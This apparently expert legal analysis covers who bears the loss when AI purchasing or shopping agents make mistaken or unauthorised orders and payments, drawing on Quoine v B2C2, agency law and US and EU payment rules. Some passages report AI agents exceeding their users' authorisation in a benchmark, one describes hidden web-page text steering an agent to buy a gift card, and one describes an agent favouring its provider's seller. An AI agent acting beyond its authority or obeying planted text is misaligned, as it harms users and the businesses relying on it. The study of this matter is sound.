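When neither a statute nor an agreement resolves the problem, the company has to argue unilateral mistake, a mistake by only one party. American courts often look to the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of case law that is not itself binding. Section 153 allows a party to avoid a contract if its mistake concerned a basic assumption and had a material adverse effect on the exchange (quoted in full in Dhanoa 2021, *Making Mistakes with Machines*). Enforcement must also be unconscionable, or the other party must have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it.

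A party that bears the risk of the mistake gets no relief. Under section 154, a party bears the risk if the contract assigns it the risk, if it knew its information was limited and went ahead anyway, or if a court finds it reasonable to place the risk there. Stern and Greenwood imagine a customer whose travel bot books a trip to Paris, France, instead of Paris, Texas. They ask whether such bots' tendency to ignore instructions is already so well known that a customer accepts the risk by using one.

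English law is stricter. A unilateral mistake typically does not make a contract void unless the other party knew of it, according to Browne Jacobson's *The impact of agentic AI on English contract law*. The firm cites *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), in which sellers of hare skins quoted a price per pound when they meant per piece. The buyer tried to hold them to the offer but lost, because the earlier negotiations and trade practice showed that he could not reasonably have believed the sellers meant it.

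The mistake must also concern a term of the contract, such as its price. In *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a racehorse trainer bought oats from a farmer after seeing a sample, then refused them because they were new and he wanted old ones. The English court said the trainer was bound even if the farmer knew he believed the oats were old. He could escape the contract only if the farmer knew he thought he was being promised old oats.

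All these tests depend on what one party knew about the other when they made the contract, but in an automated sale, perhaps neither party knew anything at that moment.

### Quoine v B2C2

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered unilateral mistake in contracts formed by trading algorithms. As far as the judges knew, no court had done so before.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and the company B2C2 traded on it using its own software. Quoine also placed orders there, using a program that copied prices from other exchanges. It accounted for about 98% of the market-making trades, which professional traders make to keep a market supplied with orders. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program, which could no longer fetch prices and stopped placing new orders to exchange ether and bitcoin. The existing orders gradually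 ran out.

By 19 April so few orders were left that the exchange's software calculated that two customers could not cover the ether they had borrowed. It bought ether on their behalf at the best available price, which was offered by B2C2. B2C2's software normally based its price on the 20 best orders on the exchange, but its programmer had added a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether so that it could keep running when there were too few orders. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

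The result was 13 trades at about 250 times the market price, in which B2C2 received around 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although its terms said a filled order was irreversible, and B2C2 sued. Quoine had posted a notice on its website reserving the right to cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that the notice had not become part of the contract.

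Quoine's main defence was that the trades were not binding because the two customers had bought ether by mistake. In Singapore, a mistake about a fundamental term makes a contract void if the other party actually knew of it. If the other party should have known but did not, a court can set the contract aside under equity, a more flexible body of rules, but only if that party also acted unconscionably.

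Four of the five judges rejected the defence. They first held that the customers were mistaken about the circumstances of the deal, not about one of its terms. Both sides' programs had worked out the price as designed, but the customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would not break down.

Assuming the mistake was of a relevant kind, the majority then asked whether B2C2 had known of it. The judges reasoned that B2C2's software, being deterministic, did only what its programmer had told it to do, so the programmer's knowledge was what counted. They asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept the fallback price, and whether he had been trying to exploit such a mistake.

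The programmer was Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2. The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the fallback price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Boonen had lowered it twice, first to 50 bitcoin and then to 10. He thought trades at that price were unlikely, but he did not rule them out and had not considered in detail how they might happen. The Court of Appeal accepted these findings, so B2C2 won on the contract.

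When the case was first decided, Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik objected on a University of Oxford (2019) law blog to making the programmer's knowledge decisive, because they thought it unrealistic to credit a programmer with knowledge of a mistake that had not yet happened. The Singapore Court of Appeal answered that it is enough if the programmer foresees, or should foresee, that counterparties might make a mistake of that type, and designs the program to exploit it. He need not foresee the particular mistake. The court also counted knowledge gained at any time up to the moment of contract, as when the person running a program learns of a mistake and leaves the program on to profit from it.

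Lord Mance, a former judge of the United Kingdom's Supreme Court, dissented. He agreed that the case did not fit the common-law rule on mistake, but would have used equity to let Quoine reverse the trades. His test was what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened, and he found the answer in Boonen's own reaction. At 6:15 the next morning, Boonen sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority gave the email little weight because Boonen had written it after the trades.

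Lord Mance described computers as "outworkers, not overlords". He did not think that people who use them should be taken to accept results anyone would at once recognise as a fundamental error. He noted that someone could cause the same failure by cutting a cable with a digger, which might put an exchange in Quoine's position through no fault of its own. Because equity would make the trades reversible rather than void from the start, a court could refuse to reverse them if an innocent third party had since bought the bitcoin.

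The majority called it artificial to imagine a human trader looking over the deal when the parties had chosen to trade without one. The parties could have bargained for a right to review or confirm the trades but had not. This is a good argument where two professional traders compete at high speed, since each needs to know that a completed trade will stand. But accepting it let B2C2 keep a windfall that its own director had immediately attributed to a breakdown. A rule like Lord Mance's would cause little uncertainty if courts confined it to errors as glaring as a price 250 times too high.

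### Programs whose output varies

The majority's focus on the programmer depends on the software being deterministic. The judges could trace B2C2's price to a number that Boonen had entered for reasons he could explain in court. A sales system built on a language model may respond differently to the same order on different days. Its output reflects its training, its instructions and chance, and perhaps no one ever decided how it should treat an order for 1,000 cartridges.

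The programmer may also have nothing to do with the deal. Dhanoa observes that Boonen was both B2C2's programmer and one of its directors, so it made little difference whose knowledge the court examined. But when a business buys software off the shelf, the programmer may know nothing about the business's customers, while the business may have picked the program precisely because it takes advantage of other people's mistakes. Dhanoa compares a court that considers only the programmer's knowledge to one that interprets a contract by asking what the drafting lawyer was thinking and ignores the client.

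The trial judge had expected the law to develop, particularly for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* examines whose mental state should count when such a system makes a contract without human involvement. One possibility is the business that runs the system. The majority's extension to "the person running the algorithm" already suggests this answer, which matches Dhanoa's proposal to ask what the contracting party itself knew. In *Contract Law and Technological Disruption*, Brownsword and DiMatteo (2025) likewise see the parties' decision to rely on technology as the central point of the case.

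Even so, the people running the business may know nothing about an individual order. Suppose the seller's AI system logs that an order is ten times the usual size and probably a mistake, then accepts it before any human has read the log. Under a test of actual knowledge, it is unclear whether the seller knew of the mistake. Lord Mance's test and article 8 avoid much of this difficulty because they depend on what a reasonable person in the seller's position would have recognised, which can be assessed whether or not the software is deterministic.

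### Ending (c) with two different sellers

Suppose first that the seller has never dealt with the company and receives an order from it for 1,000 cartridges at the seller's normal price of $50 each. Nothing in the order suggests a mistake.

The company then has to keep to the contract under all the rules above. It has not agreed on a security procedure with the seller, and neither UETA's paragraph (2) nor article 14 covers an error by the company's own software. The seller neither knew nor had reason to know of the mistake, which defeats a claim under English and Singaporean law and under article 8. Under the Restatement the company could still argue that enforcement would be unconscionable, but it is getting ordinary goods at an ordinary price. Its loss is also smaller than $50,000, since it can use the surplus cartridges later or resell them. It is reasonable for the company to bear that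 loss, because it chose the agent and could have set a working spending cap, while the seller could not see the $5,000 limit.

Now suppose the company has ordered 100 cartridges from the same seller every month for three years. An experienced salesperson who saw an order for 1,000 would probably wonder whether it was a mistake, and perhaps call the customer. But the company might be opening a new office or stocking up before a price rise, so the past orders are evidence of a mistake but not proof.

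The company has a fair chance under American law. It can argue that three years of identical orders gave the seller reason to know of the mistake, much as the earlier negotiations did in *Hartog*. The seller would reply that the company bore the risk because it let an agent place orders without an effective limit. That reply would be hard to overcome if the company knew its agent sometimes got quantities wrong.

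In a state that had enacted article 8, the regular orders would be relevant to both conditions, because they suggest that the company could not have expected an order for 1,000 and that the seller should have realised this. A history of similar errors by the agent would count against the company on the first condition.

The company has the weakest case in England and Singapore, where it generally has to show that the seller actually knew of the mistake. Deliberately ignoring the obvious counts as knowledge in Singapore, but a seller whose software accepted the order within seconds has not ignored anything. Under the majority's test in *Quoine*, the company would need evidence that someone had set up the seller's software to profit from mistaken orders, or had noticed this one and let it through. A setting that accepts any order the warehouse can fill would not be enough. Even Lord Mance's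 test might not help, because a tenfold increase in quantity at the normal price is much less obviously an error than a price 250 times too high.

The company's case would be much stronger if the seller's system had held the order as unusual and an employee had released it without asking the company. Actual-knowledge rules therefore leave a seller that checks for unusual orders more exposed than one that never looks. A rule based on what the seller should have known reduces this problem, because a court can consider the order history in the seller's records even if nobody opened it.

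## What if an agent goes beyond its user's instructions?

The company could also refuse to pay for the 1,000 cartridges by arguing that its purchasing agent had no authority to order them. If an employee had placed the order, this would be an ordinary dispute under agency law, which governs people who act for others. A court would consider what the company had told the employee and what the seller could reasonably believe about the employee's authority. It is less clear that a company can make the same argument about software.

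American courts often follow the Restatement (Third) of Agency, although, like the Restatement of Contracts, it is not binding. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) contains its main rules. In agency law, the principal is the person for whom an agent acts, which here would be the cartridge company. The Restatement's rules concern the contract with the seller. Other rules determine whether a payment was authorised and whether a website's owner has permitted the software to use the site.

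### Actual and implied authority

An agent has actual authority to do something if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes from the principal's words or conduct that the principal wants the agent to do it.

Instructions rarely cover everything, so actual authority includes implied authority to do what the task reasonably requires. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) imagine an employer who tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have cost $100 and the Postal Service $75. The assistant probably had implied authority to spend that much, because the matter was urgent and the employer set no price limit. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) points out that if the employer had set a limit of $100, the assistant might have to pay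 the extra $50.

Software agents also have to fill gaps in their instructions. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. They suggest that an instruction to buy groceries could imply "at the best cost", but what this requires is less clear when bird flu has made eggs scarce. In *Spirits in a Material World* (1999), the Canadian law professor Ian Kerr gave an example with higher stakes. He asked whether a program instructed to buy shares may also open a line of credit to pay for them, and what happens if it picks an illegitimate lender.

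The cartridge company's instruction was much clearer. It set a quantity and a price limit, so no employee could reasonably have believed the company wanted 1,000 cartridges for $50,000. If the company had said only to keep the printers supplied, an employee in a large office might reasonably have ordered that many.

### Apparent authority

Apparent authority exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone has authority to act for the principal, and that belief is traceable to the principal's own words or conduct. The principal cannot then escape the contract by citing instructions that the third party did not know about.

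DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* uses *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917) to show that a company can be liable for a promise its agent had no authority to make. The company hired singers to perform live at recitals that demonstrated how accurate its recordings were. The agent who hired them had authority to promise payment only out of each recital's revenue, but promised to pay them whatever the revenue was. The court held the company liable because unconditional payment was standard for recitals and the singers had no reason to suspect that the agent's authority was restricted.

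If agency law applied to software, a purchasing agent could bind its user in the same way. Suppose the company connects its agent to an account on the seller's ordering portal and pays for everything the agent orders. The seller can reasonably assume that the company approves similar orders from that account, even if they exceed a limit the company has set privately. If the company later withdraws the agent's permission to buy but leaves the account open, the apparent authority lasts as long as the seller's assumption remains reasonable.

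An email address at a company's domain is not enough on its own to let its user bind the company to a contract. In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006), Albert Arillotta bought old railcars for scrap after contacting the seller from an address at Recovery Express's domain. He held no position at that company, and his check for $115,757.36 bounced. The seller sued Recovery Express and lost. The court reasoned that if an email address were enough, even a night watchman could bind a company to the same contracts as its president. For the same reason, a seller that receives a large order by email from an unfamiliar AI assistant should be careful, even if the address looks right.

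Under agency law, apparent authority would probably bind the company to the order in ending (c), because the order looked ordinary and the seller did not know about the $5,000 limit.

### Ratification

A principal can also approve an unauthorised act afterwards. DeMott's *Ratification* explains that the principal is then bound as if the agent had had actual authority from the start. The principal must know all the material facts, but does not have to approve the act in words. A court may infer consent if the principal keeps the benefit of the act, or stays silent when past dealings would lead the other side to take silence as approval.

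In *Siener v. Zeff* (2008), a Colorado lawyer settled an injured client's traffic accident claim for $25,000 without permission and disappeared with the money. The client then received $25,000 from a fund that compensates victims of dishonest lawyers. The other driver's insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by keeping the fund's payment. The court held that ratification was not clear, because nothing in the client's paperwork with the fund indicated that accepting the payment would approve the settlement.

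Suppose a traveller tells a software agent to spend at most $600 on a hotel, and it books a room for $900. If the traveller sees the price and still stays there, that looks like ratification, but consent is much harder to infer if the traveller never sees the price. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" to approve, made with full knowledge of the relevant events.

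Ratification can be unfair to the other party. DeMott compares it to an option, because the principal can wait to see how prices move before deciding whether to approve the deal. The company would want to keep the order if cartridge prices rose and disown it if they fell. American law reduces this advantage by letting the other party withdraw before the principal ratifies.

### Is the software an agent at all?

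A computer program is legally "not capable of acting as a principal or an agent", according to the Restatement's official comment on section 1.04, which Powell quotes in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*. Both roles require a legal person. The comment classifies programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

DeMott, the Restatement's drafter, compares a program to a typewriter or a fax machine. If it malfunctions, even in a way nobody anticipated, the consequences for its user are the same as for any other faulty equipment. She contrasts a program, which has no private purposes, with an employee on a "frolic", who causes harm while pursuing private purposes. An employer is not liable for harm caused on a frolic.

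If the cartridge company's purchasing agent is only a tool, its order is the company's own act, and the company cannot defend itself by saying that the tool lacked authority. The company is in much the same position as if it had typed the wrong number in a letter. If agency rules apply to software by analogy, the company can argue that the order was unauthorised, but a seller who reasonably relied on the agent's apparent authority would still win.

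International drafters have also favoured the tool view. UNCITRAL's *Explanatory note on the Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications* (2006) records the commission's opinion that comparing an automated system to a sales agent "was not appropriate". The commission thought that courts could not use agency principles to limit a user's liability for a system's faulty behaviour, and that the person on whose behalf a computer was programmed should ultimately be responsible for its messages. But the convention itself leaves questions of agency to other law.

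The Restatement's comment describes programs as instrumentalities "at present", which Powell argues leaves room for change. He thinks the drafters had in mind programs that follow fixed instructions, whereas newer systems can plan and respond to unforeseen events. He would recognise such systems as persons under agency law, or at least let them act through a limited liability company they control. The American states that have legislated on AI personhood have legislated against it.

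### Kerr's case for borrowing agency rules

Kerr wanted to apply agency law's limits to software without making it a legal person. In 1999, while lawmakers were drafting the first statutes on electronic commerce, he called it a "false dichotomy" to treat software as either a legal person or a mere extension of its user.

Kerr's main example was a program that manages a factory's supplies. It has to keep production running, save warehouse space and favour certain suppliers, and these aims can conflict. Sooner or later it will make a deal that follows logically from its priorities but that nobody at the factory would have agreed to. Kerr thought it unjust to hold the factory to such a deal if the other side knew the factory would not have agreed and quickly accepted. He also thought that unlimited liability would discourage businesses from using the technology.

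Kerr pointed out that the law already lets people act through intermediaries who cannot make the same contract for themselves. For instance, a child can act as an adult's agent even if the child could not personally be bound by the contract. In ancient Rome, enslaved people had no legal personality but could still make contracts for their masters.

Kerr accepted that agency law applies only to persons, so a legislature would have to extend parts of it to software. He would have borrowed only the rules on dealings between the user and third parties, not the duties that a human agent owes to a principal. Users would be bound by the software's actions if they had consented to them or had made it appear that the software was allowed to take them. Kerr saw a possible model in Australia's Electronic Transactions Act 1999, which refers to messages sent with the "authority" of the purported sender,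 but he found it unclear whether this covered software.

One objection to letting the cartridge company escape the contract is that the seller could not recover its losses from the purchasing agent. A human agent who acts without authority can be personally liable, but Riedl and Desai note that software does not face financial penalties. The seller would then bear the loss, even though it had no control over the software.

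Users could also abuse the defence. Desai and Riedl warn that principals could keep profitable contracts and disown bad ones if agency law always favoured them. Kerr found the same problem in Roman law, where a master could choose not to authorise a slave's contracts and so bind the other side without being bound himself. Apparent authority would prevent much of this, but the parties might still have to argue over prompts and settings that only the user had seen.

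The law of mistake also protects some of the users whom Kerr wanted agency law to protect. A seller who knows that an order is an error usually cannot enforce it, whether or not the buyer's software is legally an agent. Kerr feared that a user would not count as mistaken if the law treated the software's acts as the user's own, but in *Quoine*, the Singapore court did consider whether the customers behind automated trades had been mistaken.

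Kerr's proposal would make more difference when the seller was merely careless. Apparent authority requires a reasonable belief, so a seller who ignored obvious warning signs could not rely on it. Kerr's rule would therefore give more protection to a buyer in England, where the law of mistake generally requires that the seller actually knew of the mistake. A legislature could provide similar protection without treating software as an agent by enacting article 8 of the UNCITRAL Model Law.

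Desai and Riedl prefer to use agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve, one of which is loyalty. Suppose a user asks for an item under $500, and the software finds it for $425 but buys it for $450 because its provider has a deal with the more expensive seller. A human agent who did this would breach a duty of loyalty to the user, even though the price was under the limit. The software owes no such duty, so the user would need a claim against the provider.

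### How often do software agents exceed their instructions?

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether software agents stay within what their users have authorised. The researchers collected 44 real cases in which agents had overstepped and developed them into 286 tasks in areas such as shopping, finance and office work. For each task they wrote an instruction, a definition of success and a list of actions that the user had not authorised. The agents did not see this list, and the test environment did not block the actions on it.

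The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3. They ran each model at low and high reasoning effort in three software frameworks, for 6,864 runs in total. The agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations of model, effort and framework. Higher reasoning effort made almost no difference to the overall rate.

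In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures, such as an unclear instruction or a tempting shortcut (23.5% of runs), than when a third party had planted malicious text (17.6%).

These figures do not measure how often agents overstep in everyday use, because the researchers built the tasks around situations in which agents had already overstepped. They also limited each run to about five minutes, so the results provide little evidence about agents that work for days.

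Agents that asked the user a question before finishing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This suggests, but does not prove, that asking helps. The "user" was another AI model that always replied and consistently refused unauthorised actions, whereas a real manager might be away or approve a request without reading it.

Some of the tasks also show how hard it can be to decide what a user has authorised. In one, a user told the software to send a booking agent the dates of the user's performances, which were in a set of show records. The list of unauthorised actions included sending the full records, which contained guest lists and venue access codes. The software sent the dates along with the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. There was no dispute about what had been sent, but a human reviewer thought that it went beyond permission to send "show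 date information", and the AI model that judged the runs disagreed.

Under agency law, the answer would depend on what a reasonable assistant would have understood from the instruction. A booking agent can hardly use a list of dates without knowing the cities and venues, so there is a good argument that the instruction implied permission to send those too. Sending the ticket tier is harder to justify.

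The human reviewer and the AI judge agreed on 97 of the 100 runs both assessed, so such disputes were rare in the benchmark. But they were applying a list the researchers had already written, which a court would not have. The researchers deliberately included instructions that were vague or had two plausible meanings. A user who gives such an instruction would have a weak claim that the agent lacked authority, since a human agent may rely on a reasonable reading. Some of the runs the benchmark counts as unauthorised might therefore be authorised under agency law.

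### Setting limits by contract

Businesses can avoid some of these disputes by agreeing on limits before their systems start trading. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), from a joint project of the European Law Institute and UNCITRAL, provides terms for this purpose. The version of 28 May 2026 is a working draft that the institute has not yet approved. The terms would apply only between businesses that included them in a contract, such as a framework agreement for future orders or the rules of an online marketplace.

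Under the draft, the parties can list the systems that each side may use or allow any suitable system. Each party must then make sure that its system's settings match the limits in the contract. The parties can also define an "unexpected outcome" as one of the following:

- an action outside the limits or purposes in the contract
- an action that the parties could not reasonably have expected
- an action that departs from the settings or objectives that the user chose in accordance with the contract

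If the cartridge company and the seller agree that no automated order may exceed $5,000, the order for $50,000 is an unexpected outcome under the definition based on contractual limits. Nobody has to examine the agent's prompt to establish this. A definition based on the user's settings gives the seller less certainty, because the seller may not be able to see those settings.

The draft has four options for what happens next:

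| Option | Effect on the company |
|---|---|
| A | The unexpected order does not bind the company. |
| B | The company can promptly object to an order that it could not reasonably have expected, but it escapes the order only if the seller agrees. |
| C | The order does not bind the company, which must promptly tell the seller that it rejects the order. It can instead choose to accept the order and promptly confirm this. |
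| D | The order does not bind the company if it promptly notifies the seller. Otherwise the order stands. |

Option C gives the company a choice much like ratification without requiring anyone to decide whether software can be an agent, but it does not specify what happens if the company stays silent. Option D does, so it is probably more useful to a seller that needs to know when it can safely ship. The parties could make Option D even clearer by replacing "prompt" with a fixed number of hours.

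Even if the company escaped the order, it might still be liable. If it had put the $5,000 limit only in a prompt and not in the system's settings, the seller could argue that the company had broken its promise to configure the system correctly and owed compensation for any resulting loss.

### Ending (d): the seller knew about the limit

In ending (d), the two companies have no such terms, but the seller accepts the order knowing about the $5,000 limit. The cartridge company has a strong case if agency rules apply, because its purchasing agent had no actual authority to spend $50,000 and the seller could not reasonably have believed that it did.

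If the agent is only a tool, the company has to rely on the law of mistake. The seller's knowledge of the limit helps here too, because an order for ten times that limit suggests that something has gone wrong. The company could argue that the seller had reason to know of the mistake, which can be enough in the United States. In a jurisdiction that had enacted article 8 of the UNCITRAL Model Law, it could make a similar argument.

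The seller might reply that it thought the company had raised its limit, but this reply is weak under agency law because an agent cannot create authority for itself by claiming to have it. The seller would need some sign from the company. If the software is a tool, however, the order is a message from the company, and the seller can argue that the order replaced the earlier limit. A court would then have to consider how and when the seller learned of the limit. The argument would probably fail if a manager had confirmed the limit the week before, but it could succeed if someone had mentioned it in passing two years earlier.

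Using software to accept the order does not necessarily help the seller. A business generally counts as knowing what its employees learn in their jobs, so it may be enough that the company told the salesperson who handles its account. That may not be enough in England and Singapore if nobody saw the order before the software accepted it.

The company should therefore usually win in ending (d), but its case is less certain where courts treat the software as a tool and require actual knowledge of the mistake.

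### Ending (e): the company keeps the cartridges

In ending (e), the company will almost certainly have to pay. If the seller did not know about the limit, the order was probably binding once the seller accepted it, whether the software counts as a tool or an agent. By using the cartridges after discovering the error, the company would also normally give up any right to cancel the contract for mistake.

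Ratification matters if the seller knew about the limit, because the original order might then not have been binding. If a purchasing manager learns what the agent did and lets the office keep using the cartridges, a court can infer that the company has approved the order. It is not enough that a warehouse worker unpacks the boxes without knowing that anything is wrong. California courts look for conduct that is "inconsistent with any reasonable intention" other than approval, according to Justia's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification*.

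Applying this rule to software raises a technical problem. In a telemarketing case that the American Law Institute summarises, a federal appeals court held that four companies could not ratify the acts of a business that was not their agent and had not claimed to be. If a program can never be an agent, strictly speaking the company cannot ratify its order either. But the seller could still argue that delivering the cartridges was a new offer, which the company accepted by knowingly using them.

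Unless the seller agrees, the company cannot keep the 100 cartridges it wanted at the agreed price and reject the other 900, because in American law a principal must ratify the whole transaction or none of it. If the company wants to dispute the order, it should stop using the cartridges and tell the seller as soon as it notices the error.

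## Does a payment made by an agent count as authorised?

Suppose the company notices the order only after paying the $50,000. Besides disputing the contract with the seller, it can ask its bank or card issuer to return the money. Under payment law, the main question is whether the account holder authorised this particular transfer.

Whether a payment was authorised is a separate question from whether the contract of sale is binding. If the bank refunds the buyer but the contract is binding, the seller can still sue for the price. If the buyer authorised the payment but a court later sets the contract aside for mistake, the buyer has to recover the money from the seller, not the bank.

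Most of these rules protect consumers, so a smaller purchase illustrates them better. Suppose a user gives a shopping agent her card details and tells it to buy a pair of size 42 shoes for up to $200. In one version, the agent buys size 40 for $180, and in another, it buys size 42 for $250.

### American debit cards

In the United States, Regulation E covers debit card payments and other electronic transfers from consumer accounts. Under its definition, quoted in Bankers Compliance's *Electronic Fund Transfers*, a transfer is unauthorised only if someone other than the consumer initiated it "without actual authority" and the consumer received no benefit from it.

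Under an exception that is important for software agents, a transfer is not unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it the "access device" for the account, unless the consumer had told the bank that this person could no longer make transfers. Access devices include debit cards, PINs and other means that a consumer may use to initiate a transfer, according to the official comment in the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*. Card details saved in a shopping agent probably count as an access device.

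If a transfer is unauthorised, eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* limits what the consumer can lose:

- The limit is $50 if the consumer tells the bank within two business days of learning that someone has lost or stolen the access device.
- It rises to $500 if the consumer takes longer.
- If an unauthorised transfer appears on a statement, the consumer has 60 days from when the bank sends it to report the transfer. After that, the consumer may have to bear any further transfers that an earlier report would have prevented, with no fixed limit.

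None of these limits applies to a transfer that falls within the exception, so the consumer bears the full amount.

The definition of an unauthorised transfer refers to a "person other than the consumer", and software is not a person. If the agent is the user's tool, she arguably made the transfer herself, so it was not unauthorised. If the provider made the transfer by running the agent, the exception applies because she gave the provider her card details, so she loses in that case too.

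Her best reply is that she never gave the agent a means of paying $250. This would be plausible if her bank had issued a separate card number for the agent, with a $200 limit, and then let a larger payment through. The argument is much weaker if the limit was only in her instructions, which the bank never saw.

If a thief steals the card details from the provider, the user's losses are limited. The exception does not apply because she did not give the thief access.

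### American credit cards

Under Regulation Z's credit card rules (CFPB, *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*), the use of a card is unauthorised if the person using it has no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder receives no benefit. The cardholder is liable for at most $50 if the use is unauthorised.

Under an official comment, a cardholder who lets someone else, such as a relative or coworker, use her card is liable for purchases that exceed the authority she gave, unless she has told the issuer that the person may no longer use the card. The comment was clearly about people, but a shopping agent that overspends is in much the same position as the relative.

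State or other law determines whether someone had authority. In a federal appeals case on FindLaw, a woman named Moore had made charges on the American Express card of a company, DBI, without its permission. The court held that DBI could give her apparent authority by repeatedly paying statements that listed her charges. A user who keeps paying for an agent's unwanted purchases without complaint risks giving the agent apparent authority in a similar way.

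Two other comments protect cardholders against outsiders. Under one, if someone without authority orders goods online using only the details printed on a card, the cardholder owes nothing, not even $50. Under the other, a transaction is unauthorised if a person initiated it through fraud. If a criminal hides text on a web page that causes a user's agent to buy the criminal a gift card, the user has a good argument that the criminal initiated the purchase through fraud, even though she gave the agent her card.

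Unlike Regulation E, this part of Regulation Z also protects companies, but an issuer that provides ten or more cards for an organisation's employees can agree on different terms with the organisation. If the cartridge company had paid by corporate card, it would probably still be liable, because it gave its purchasing agent the card.

### Consent in the European Union

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), which member states have put into national law, treats a payment as authorised only if the payer has consented to its execution, as Ashurst explain in a discussion of AI agents. The payer and the payment provider agree on the form of that consent. Unlike Regulation E, PSD2 has no general exception for people to whom the payer gave access.

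Osborne Clarke expect disputes over agents to focus on whether the user authorised the specific payee, amount and timing, and whether anyone can prove it. A user who has only set a budget may have chosen none of these exactly. Pinsent Masons raise the same problem under the United Kingdom's similar rules, where it is unclear which purchases a user has authorised if she gives an agent £100 a month to spend. They suggest that regulators could divide authorisation into stages, starting with what the user originally allowed the agent to do. According to Freshfields (2026), there was no guidance on who is liable when an agent exceeds a customer's spending limit.

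If a payment is unauthorised, the bank must refund it quickly. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Payment services* (2026) summarises a judgment of 15 October about a bank customer in Poland who was selling something online. A fraudster sent her to a copy of her bank's website, where she entered her login details, and then took about €700 from her account. The bank refused to refund her because it considered her grossly negligent.

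The court held that the bank had to refund the customer first, by the end of the next business day. The only exception is when a bank has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports them to the authorities. The bank can claim the money back later if it proves the customer was grossly negligent.

A bank might likewise argue that a user was grossly negligent in giving her login to a software agent. After this judgment, the bank cannot use that argument to delay refunding an unauthorised payment. But the user must first establish that the payment was unauthorised, which is difficult when her own agent made it.

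A new Payment Services Regulation will replace many of these rules, but it is not yet law. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A European Parliament committee approved the text on 1 December. The final vote is listed for 14 December (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). The regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force. Its rules on checking a payee's name would apply six months later (Mondaq, *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*).

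Article 51 of the new regulation could help people who use shopping agents. Customers could limit how much can be spent with each of their payment methods, in a single payment or over a period, and the bank could not change these limits without their agreement. If a customer raised a limit by app or phone, the increase would take effect after four hours by default. A bank that enforced such a limit would block any payment that exceeded it, even if the agent failed to follow its instructions.

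The regulation's new refund for impersonation fraud would not cover an agent deceived by a fake shoe shop, because it covers consumers whom a fraudster manipulates by pretending to be their bank.

### Are the shoe payments unauthorised?

| Payment method | Size 40 for $180 | Size 42 for $250 |
|---|---|---|
| US debit card | Authorised, but the wrong shoes | Probably authorised, because the user gave the agent access |
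| US credit card | Authorised, but the wrong shoes | Probably authorised, for much the same reason |
| EU payment | Probably authorised, but the wrong shoes | Unclear |

The first purchase is the wrong size, but the payment is authorised because the user allowed the agent to pay a shop up to $200 for shoes. She could object that she no more allowed it to buy size 40 than to spend $250, but the size concerns what she bought, not the transfer. She can try to return the shoes, and in the EU she can normally withdraw from the purchase within 14 days.

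Credit cardholders in the United States can also dispute some payments that they authorised. Regulation Z treats a charge as a billing error if the seller did not deliver the goods as agreed. This rule would help the user if the agent had ordered size 42 and the shop had sent size 40, but here the shop sent what the agent ordered.

In the second purchase, the agent clearly exceeded its instructions, but the user has little protection under American law because she gave the agent her card. Wearing the shoes would weaken her case further, because both American definitions of an unauthorised payment require that she receive no benefit.

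Suppose a customer tells her agent to spend at most $200, and it makes a payment of $250. Under EU law, whether the payment counts as authorised depends mainly on where she set the limit. If she had agreed the limit with her bank, she did not consent to the payment, and the bank should refund it. If the limit was only in her message to the agent, the bank can argue that it received a valid payment order in the agreed form. She can answer that the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) requires her own consent, and that she never gave it for this amount.

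A refund would cover the whole $250, not only the extra $50, because there was only one payment. The shop could then demand the price from her if the sale was still binding.

### The Agent Payments Protocol

Some of this uncertainty comes from poor evidence, because the shop and the bank usually cannot see what the user told her agent. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, is meant to give them a record they can check. Google later said it was handing the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards (*We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*).

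AP2 uses mandates, which are signed records of what the user allowed the agent to buy or pay for. The current version, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two types. The merchant checks the Checkout Mandate, which covers the goods. The merchant's payment processor, the "credential provider" (which supplies the means of payment) and sometimes the card network check the Payment Mandate, which covers the payment.

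Each mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate records the user's conditions, such as a size and a budget, before the agent has found a particular item. A closed mandate records approval of one specific purchase.

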